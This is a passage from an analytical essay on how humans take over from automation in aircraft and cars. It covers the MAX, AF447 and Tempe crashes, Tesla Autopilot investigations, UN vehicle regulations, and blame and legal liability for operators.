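In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found that engineers had no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that later research had probably produced better methods, but that certification did not yet require them.

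The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS. The new MCAS compares both sensors, shuts off if they disagree substantially and activates only once for each high-angle event. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column alone. The FAA also required simulator training. These changes make the pilots' task easier and reduce how often they have to perform it.

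In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes that consider "realistic pilot response times". It also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Congress later exempted the remaining MAX versions from this deadline, but required them to have additional angle-of-attack information and a way to silence false stall warnings.

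The FAA revised its main system-safety rule and the accompanying guidance in August 2024. Most of the changes concern combinations of failures, particularly hidden faults that leave an aircraft one more failure away from disaster. Manufacturers can still assume that pilots will respond in a certain way when they classify how severe a failure is, so the evidence for each assumed response still matters.

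### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had working controls throughout, but they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost their automatic protection against stalling. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. The aircraft would probably have stayed level if the crew had held its usual pitch and power.

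Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

The cockpit indications made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid and the warning returned. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, also prompted nose-up inputs at times. The NTSB compares the case with the MAX accidents and cites the BEA's conclusion that the series of failure messages did not help the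 crew diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure.

The pilots had not trained in manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and automation gave them little chance to practise it. The BEA concluded more generally that aviation's safety model assumes pilots will first stabilise the aircraft, then diagnose the problem and choose the matching procedure. In a sudden and confusing handover, they may fail to stabilise the aircraft, and then they cannot use the procedure.

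The crew's share of the responsibility remains contested. In earlier airspeed losses that the BEA examined, other crews had kept control, which supports the view that these pilots made an avoidable error. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that such accounts focus on the last people to act and overlook how the automation shaped their role, but she offers no new evidence about the cause of the crash. The earlier cases show that a crew could keep control, but there were too few of them to establish that nearly every crew would.

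### When pilots do save the aircraft

Accident reports give a one-sided picture of pilots because they leave out the flights on which pilots dealt with a problem. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to correct this in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). They used an industry estimate, based partly on observations from the cockpit, that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016, so pilots would have managed nearly 49 million malfunctions. There were 388 accidents in the same period. Even if human error contributed to 80 per cent of them, pilots would have managed about 157,000 malfunctions for each such accident.

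Most malfunctions are minor, and many would have caused no accident even if the pilots had done nothing, so this ratio is not the success rate for dangerous failures. It does show why removing pilots could create new risks, since automation would have to handle the many irregularities that pilots now deal with routinely.

Pilots have also handled very serious failures. In 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew faced a long series of failure messages and took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures. All 469 people on board survived. The aircraft remained controllable in the meantime, and five experienced pilots were in the cockpit to share the work.

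Investigators recreated the Lion Air fault in Boeing's simulator in December 2018 and found that crews managed better when the aircraft was stable. They told some crews to leave the flaps extended, which kept MCAS from activating. According to KNKT, these crews faced the stick shaker and disagreeing instruments, worked through the checklists and returned to land without significant difficulty. With the flaps retracted and the nose-down trim building up, crews struggled to finish the airspeed checklist. After two full MCAS activations without correcting trim, one participant described the control column as "too heavy".

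## Driving: from driver assistance to takeover requests

Airline pilots train for failures, and the crews in the accidents described above had minutes to respond. Drivers often have only seconds, and few have practised taking over from automation. Their duties depend on how much of the driving the car does. Drivers using driver assistance must watch the road constantly, and so must employees who supervise self-driving prototypes. Drivers of Level 3 cars may look away but must take over on request. In a driverless car, the only human who can help may be in an office hundreds of miles away.

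### Driver assistance: what regulators found about Autopilot

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a Tesla drove into a tractor-trailer on a Florida highway in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA calculated that he should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds. It closed that investigation in 2017 without finding a defect. In another fatal crash, in July 2023, a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across a highway. NHTSA again judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

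By then the regulator was well into the second investigation, which led to the December 2023 recall. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully in use or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 13 of these crashes were fatal. The visibility data given earlier show that most of the drivers had time to act, even though Autopilot sometimes switched off less than a second before impact. However, in 78 per cent of the incidents with data on the driver's response, drivers did not steer or began steering less than a second before the crash.

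Drivers had much less opportunity to react in the 53 crashes where the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road while Autopilot was steering. The car generally left its lane almost immediately. The driver could have slowed down or steered by hand beforehand, but probably could not have regained control by reacting quickly.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems to find out why Autopilot drivers were so often disengaged. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system usable in a wide range of conditions. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted, then switched its steering off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. A Tesla driver who wanted to stay involved therefore had to keep switching the assistance back on. NHTSA also objected to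 the name "Autopilot", which it thought could lead drivers to trust the system too much. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and called the resulting misuse foreseeable.

These findings explain how the crashes happened but not how often cars using Autopilot crash. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mainly those severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the US. NHTSA therefore did not rely on simply comparing manufacturers' crash rates.

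Evidence from other countries is thinner. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, collected news reports of 4,669 crashes in which drivers had been using Level 1 or 2 assistance. Where the reports gave human causes, they mentioned distraction in 28.7 per cent of these crashes and 9.8 per cent of crashes involving other vehicles. This fits NHTSA's account, but journalists choose which crashes to cover and may find a distracted driver in an automated car especially newsworthy. The comparison also cannot show whether assistance made drivers less attentive or inattentive drivers used it more.

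### After the recall

Tesla's remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

In October 2025 NHTSA also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which can turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights. FSD is still Level 2, so the driver must supervise it throughout. The investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles and followed 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for instance by driving through red lights or into the wrong lane. One of the agency's questions was whether drivers had enough time to respond to the unexpected behaviour.

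A red light shows why they might not. Suppose a car approaches one at 20 m/s (72 km/h). If it normally brakes at 3 m/s², it should start 67 m before the line. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can still stop from 25 m away. The driver has no reason to suspect a fault until the car passes the first point, and must brake by the second, which the car reaches 2.1 seconds later. In general:

available time = (v/2) × (1/normal braking − 1/emergency braking)

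At 10 m/s the driver has only one second, because the two points are much closer together. A driver can gain time by braking before the car would, but a driver who brakes early at every junction gets little use from the system.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which it upgraded in March 2026. In crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact, too late for anyone relying on the car.

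### UN Regulation 171: keeping the driver engaged

The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and many other countries apply common vehicle rules drawn up through the United Nations. Manufacturers in the United States, which does not apply these rules, certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed. It leaves the driver responsible for driving but requires the manufacturer to help the driver carry out that duty.

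The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away from the road for about five seconds, the car must tell them to look back. If they do not, it must intensify the warning and eventually bring itself to a controlled stop. Manufacturers must not describe the system in a way that leads customers to overestimate it. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways and let the car itself start some manoeuvres, such as lane changes.

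These rules address the weak driver monitoring and misleading name that NHTSA criticised in Autopilot. They still allow a driver to look away from the road for five seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 180 metres. The Volvo experiments also showed that a driver can watch the road and still fail to act, which the rules do not prevent.

### Supervised testing: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a prototype self-driving Volvo operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was eventually meant to need no driver, but during testing Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table is based on the second-by-second record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

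| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
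| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises a bicycle in its path and an emergency, but suppresses braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The software also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The risk was foreseeable, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators often met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company trained operators for it.

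Uber had designed the system to wait one second when it detected an emergency that required very hard braking. Engineers wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and they expected the operator to act if the danger was real. The car did not alert the operator when the wait began. If maximum automated braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system would not use it just to reduce the impact speed.

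Besides imposing the wait, the system limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under this limit, at the recorded speeds, a car that started braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before the impact, would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could have been a second safeguard, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

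### Could an attentive operator have prevented it?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Investigators returned to the road at night and found it much better lit than it looks in the video from the car. They estimated that the operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, 243 feet (74 metres) from the collision point, and the higher one from when its sensors first detected her, at 350 feet (107 metres).

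The NTSB's estimate is slightly conservative because it subtracts the car's full stopping time, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one moving at constant speed. The earlier formula for available time gives 2.7 and 4.3 seconds. With the takeover times assumed in that example, roughly 55 to 85 per cent of people would have stopped the car in time.

The car may not have needed to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 cm) to get clear of it. That takes about half a second at a normal walking pace, and full braking from one second before the impact would have delayed the car by about that much.

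On the other hand, the car gave no useful warning. An attentive operator would have had to realise that it was not going to slow down for someone it appeared able to see. In a police test, an officer could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Even so, this crash differs from those the person had no chance of preventing. The operator was not watching the road, although she probably had enough time to act and had working brakes and full authority to use them.

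While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records show that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said that this was her personal phone, which was on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

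The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had done too little about a foreseeable decline in attention. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. This let it run more cars, but the remaining operator had to make notes on the tablet as well as watch the road. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operator, and when they did, it was usually because someone had reported a violation. In less than a year, they found 18 operators using phones.

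Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Macrae adds that Uber could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, and that employees could not stop testing when they had a safety concern. He also cites press reports of pressure to drive as many miles as possible. These conditions made it likely that some operator would eventually be inattentive when the car needed help, though they do not excuse watching a screen.

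When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and added a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and limited the cars to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash without the operator intervening.

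### The prosecution

Only the operator faced criminal charges. Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 the county attorney handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020).

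Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, and her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once it put her in the car alone. The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, which was due to end in July 2026.

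Both arguments are compatible with the NTSB's findings. Vasquez could have done her job on that trip, but Uber had little reason to assume that every operator would do it on every trip.

### UN Regulation 157: the takeover sequence

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 cars on motorways and similar roads, where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Drivers may look away from the road but must stay belted in their seats and able to take over.

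The handover follows these steps:

1. The system detects that it will need the driver. The reason may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one, such as roadworks or bad weather, or a technical failure.
2. It issues a takeover request. For a planned event, it must do so early enough to stop the car before the event if the driver does not respond.
3. It continues to drive, slowing down if necessary. Within four seconds it must make the request more insistent.
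4. The driver takes over, for instance by holding the wheel and steering or braking. If the driver has only taken hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before it switches off.
5. If the driver does not take over, the system begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

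At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate. The system must therefore be able to keep driving for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after issuing a takeover request.

The system must also check that the driver is available to respond, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could go unnoticed for 30 seconds, and almost a minute could pass before the car begins to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the car can deal with hazards itself in the meantime.

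Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) warn in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* that carmakers and the law may expect drivers to exercise control they do not have. In the experiments described earlier, ten seconds was more than enough for the average driver to take over, but too short for the slowest. Under Regulation 157, the car stops if the driver doesn't respond, so the system does not depend on the slowest drivers taking over in time.

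Nor does it leave imminent collisions to the driver. The system must brake or steer by itself when a crash is about to happen. For a vehicle cutting into the lane, the original text required it to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeded

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The last term allows the system 0.35 seconds to start braking. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the system must avoid a collision whenever it has more than about 1.2 seconds to do so, which is far less time than most people need to resume driving. This requirement largely answers de Winter and colleagues' objection to handing emergencies to a human.

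The takeover sequence has two gaps. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the minimal-risk manoeuvre may begin immediately and the system may no longer meet all its normal requirements, so the driver could have to help with much less than ten seconds' notice. The sequence also does not help with silent failures, which a driver who is legitimately watching a film has almost no chance of noticing. A manufacturer therefore cannot count human intervention as a safeguard against silent failures.

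Automatic lane changes make the final stop safer, because the car may be able to reach the hard shoulder.

The newest UN draft rules also cover roads other than motorways and vehicles without a driver. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed draft regulations for automated driving systems in general and sent them for a June vote. The drafts would require systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and monitor vehicles in service. Where a system still relies on a person to take over, the safety case is the natural place to show that the person can do so.

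### Remote helpers of driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ remote staff to help the cars, but most of these staff do not drive them. Waymo, the largest US operator, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote assistants advise a car when it requests help, such as on which lane to use around an obstruction, and that the car remains in control of the driving and can reject their advice. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a car at low speed as a last resort.

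Waymo said its typical connection delay was about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The connection is a small part of the problem, because the assistant also has to understand a scene they were not watching, through the car's cameras and without feeling its movement. If that takes as long as the average takeover in the experiments, the car travels another 36 metres before they respond. A remote assistant can help a car that has stopped or slowed down and can wait for an answer, but cannot be expected to prevent a sudden collision.

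The wait can also be much longer than the connection delay. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars. If each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, an average of 25 assistants are busy, and cars rarely have to wait. If an unusual event makes every car ask once every five minutes, the fleet needs 300 assistants.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo later said that a surge in these requests had caused delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A fallback that works for one car at a time may fail when the same problem affects the whole fleet.

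Remote assistants can also introduce errors. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the assistant wrongly said they were off, and the car drove past the bus. The assistant had enough time, because the car was waiting, and enough authority, because the car acted on the answer. Checking that answer against the car's own view of the flashing lights would have protected the children better than relying on the answer alone.

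## Who is blamed and who is legally responsible

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the operator, although investigators had also found serious failings at Uber. Elish argues that blame often falls this way when people and automation share control, and calls the pattern a "moral crumple zone". The person nearest the accident absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation for working properly, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This can happen without anybody intending it.

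Elish writes about public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside, but she expects those perceptions to influence the law. For example, people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights.

### Three Mile Island

Her industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which developed in five steps:

1. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the water that removed heat from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed.
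2. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away through it.
3. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.
4. The operators had no direct reading of how much water covered the core. They judged it from a connected tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water.
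5. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically to replace it.

More than a third of the reactor core melted in the accident at Three Mile Island. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated it criticised the plant's management and control room, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

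Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that their mistakes followed from other people's decisions. Designers had given them a misleading picture of the reactor, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe. The operators' mistake was also foreseeable. The commission found that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, had misread the same indication in 1977 and cut back the cooling water. An engineer at the manufacturer recommended new instructions for operators, but the company did not send them out before the accident in Pennsylvania.

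### The pilot's legal responsibility

In an earlier study, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), Elish and Tim Hwang traced how US law dealt with autopilots. Federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), which followed a collision with a military aircraft flying on autopilot, a federal court held that pilots must keep a constant lookout even when the autopilot is on.

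The rule stayed the same for decades while automation took over more of the flying. Elish adds that certification reinforces it, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails because the handover was confusing, no certified part has malfunctioned, so the only failure to record is the pilot's. Meanwhile, the technology gets the credit for safe flights. When Airbus introduced the A320 in the 1980s, an aviation expert told a newspaper that it would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

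Giving one person final authority makes sense because somebody must be able to overrule the equipment in an emergency. Elish also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. But the rule that the pilot is in command doesn't establish whether the pilot had the information and training to use that authority.

### When the operator deserves blame

Not every operator of a failed machine ends up in a moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation-therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians who operated it. Elish suggests two reasons. The overdoses came to light slowly, so investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports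 of pain.

The idea of a moral crumple zone helps predict who will be blamed, but not how much blame they deserve. Porter and colleagues' conditions (choice, foresight and falling short of a reasonable standard) are more useful for judging what they deserve. The operators at Three Mile Island could physically have left the pumps running, but their readings made shutting them off look like the safe choice. The Tempe operator knew her job was to watch the road and was able to do it. Calling her a moral crumple zone is a fair criticism of prosecutors who charged nobody else, but it does not show she was blameless.

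Sometimes people cannot act at the decisive moment because of an earlier choice. A driver reaching for a phone on the floor cannot respond to a hazard, but could have left the phone there. Philosophers call basing blame on the earlier choice "tracing". Tracing works only if the person made such a choice and its danger was foreseeable. A driver whose mind wanders after an hour of uneventful automation has usually not decided to stop paying attention.

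Tracing also applies to companies. Uber made an earlier choice too when it decided to put one operator in each car instead of two, and its managers had months to think about it.

### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested whether people judge humans and machines by the same standard. Participants read about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards defective automation, and suggested that national legislation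 might be needed.

Those scenarios did not address whether the human was able to intervene. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car drove itself successfully for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver did not take over, and the car crashed. In one version, the driver had been attentive. In the other four, the driver had been distracted for a short or long time, either by the entertainment system or by their own thoughts.

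Participants rated the driver's awareness, ability to take over and responsibility from 0 to 100. These averages are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Rating of the driver | Attentive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 81 | 34 |
| Ability to take over successfully | 75 | 41 |
| Responsibility for the crash | 73 | 86 |

Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to prevent the crash, but held them more responsible. That is reasonable if the driver chose to read the news, but participants gave about as much blame to drivers whose minds had simply wandered. They also held the manufacturer and the car far less responsible than the driver, and did not shift blame towards them when the driver was less able to act.

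The study had enough participants to rule out a strong link between ability and blame. According to its 99 per cent confidence interval, a driver who seemed 50 points less able would receive at most about 12 points less blame. If blame fell by one point for each point of ability lost, the difference would be 50 points.

In their comments, many participants argued that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have known from the manual what it required. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react. Most participants had rarely or never used partial automation, and the researchers had not told them how it affects attention. The "long" daydream in the stories, as printed in the article, lasts only "a few seconds", so the study is a weak test of whether the length of a distraction matters.

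Other experiments that Beckers and colleagues cite found that people shift blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the car has no steering wheel or other way to override it. Participants seem to care much more about whether the driver had controls than about whether the driver had a realistic chance to use them.

In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du found that participants blamed automation more than a human for causing an equivalent crash. The leniency towards machines that Awad's team observed may therefore be specific to crashes that a human could also have prevented. All these studies used short hypothetical stories, whereas jurors hear days of evidence about what the driver and the manufacturer knew.

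### Can a duty bind someone who cannot fulfil it?

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. On this view, if a car swerves towards a barrier and hits it half a second later, too soon for any driver to respond, the driver had no duty to prevent the crash, even if that duty was written in a manual.

The driver may have had an earlier duty to stay alert, or to avoid using a system they could not supervise. A duty to stay alert is reasonable when being alert would help, but in this example even an alert driver would have crashed. The driver could have prevented the crash only by not using the system, and a manufacturer that sells the system for people to use can hardly rely on a duty not to use it.

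A driver may be able to stay alert on any one trip but not on all of them. Suppose a conscientious driver has a serious lapse on one trip in 1,000. Over 1,000 trips, the chance of at least one lapse is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000). The driver could have avoided any particular lapse, so some blame may be fair, but almost nobody could avoid all of them. A designer who counts on drivers never to lapse is therefore making a mistake, even if each lapse is the driver's fault.

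The participants in the blame experiment gave a different reply, that people accept the risk when they choose to use the system. There is something to this. Nobody has to switch on a steering assistant, and those who do get the benefit of it. But the argument has several weaknesses:

- Drivers can accept only a risk they understand. Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The other 93 per cent may still not have known how much supervising automation would dull their attention.
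- Employees often have no real choice. A nurse or a test driver may have to use the system or leave the job.
- A driver cannot accept a risk on behalf of pedestrians and other road users.
- Agreeing to do something does not make a person able to do it.

Accepting a risk can justify making someone pay for harm they could not prevent, much as an insurer does, but not blaming or punishing them for it. Legal systems can separate the duty to pay from blame and punishment, and recent laws have begun to do so.

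### The UK: immunity for the user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, responsible for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring or controlling it. The government plans to bring the scheme fully into force in the second half of 2027.

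The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the system is on. This person cannot commit an offence through how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but still has other duties, such as arranging insurance. The immunity does not cover someone who deliberately interferes with the system.

When the car issues a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over, a transition period starts. The user remains immune until this period ends, then becomes legally responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the controls. The Act's conditions for authorisation are meant to make this fair. Under them, users must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who does not respond.

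The immunity ends only after the user has had an opportunity to regain control. A silent failure produces no transition demand, so the user does not become responsible for it. The scheme's fairness will depend on how much time regulators require for the handover, because some drivers take several times as long as others to take over.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car was driving itself, its insurer compensates victims without waiting for anyone to settle who was responsible. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

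These protections do not cover drivers who use driver assistance. A car that needs constant supervision is not self-driving under the Act, so the driver is legally responsible for everything the car does. However, the Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself.

### The EU: making oversight possible

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit decisions.

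Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse decisions, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An organisation that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

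These provisions cover most of the conditions for control, namely noticing, understanding, means and authority. But Article 14 does not state how much time a person must have to intervene, and knowing about automation bias does not reliably prevent it. A provider could supply a stop button and a warning about bias for a system whose decisions nobody can check in time. It is not yet clear whether regulators would accept that as effective oversight.

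The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to them directly, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

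The AI Act does not specify who must compensate injured people. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, partly does. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to a victim on the grounds that someone else, such as an inattentive operator, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that person afterwards.

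### The US: *Benavides v. Tesla*

US states mostly leave such cases to general liability law and juries. The most important verdict so far concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, raising the speed from 45 to 62 mph (100 km/h), then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

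McGee could have prevented this crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. According to the formula given earlier, an attentive driver who could brake at 8 m/s² had about nine seconds to start braking. McGee also accepted that it was his job to stop at signs, and told the emergency operator that he had not been looking.

The court's pre-trial order also describes what Tesla and the car contributed:

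- The manual stated that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane country road.
- In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on using it. He had one strikeout on the fatal trip and was one warning away from another.
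- The car's software detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking. A message on the display, 66 seconds before the crash, had warned that the cruise control would not brake.
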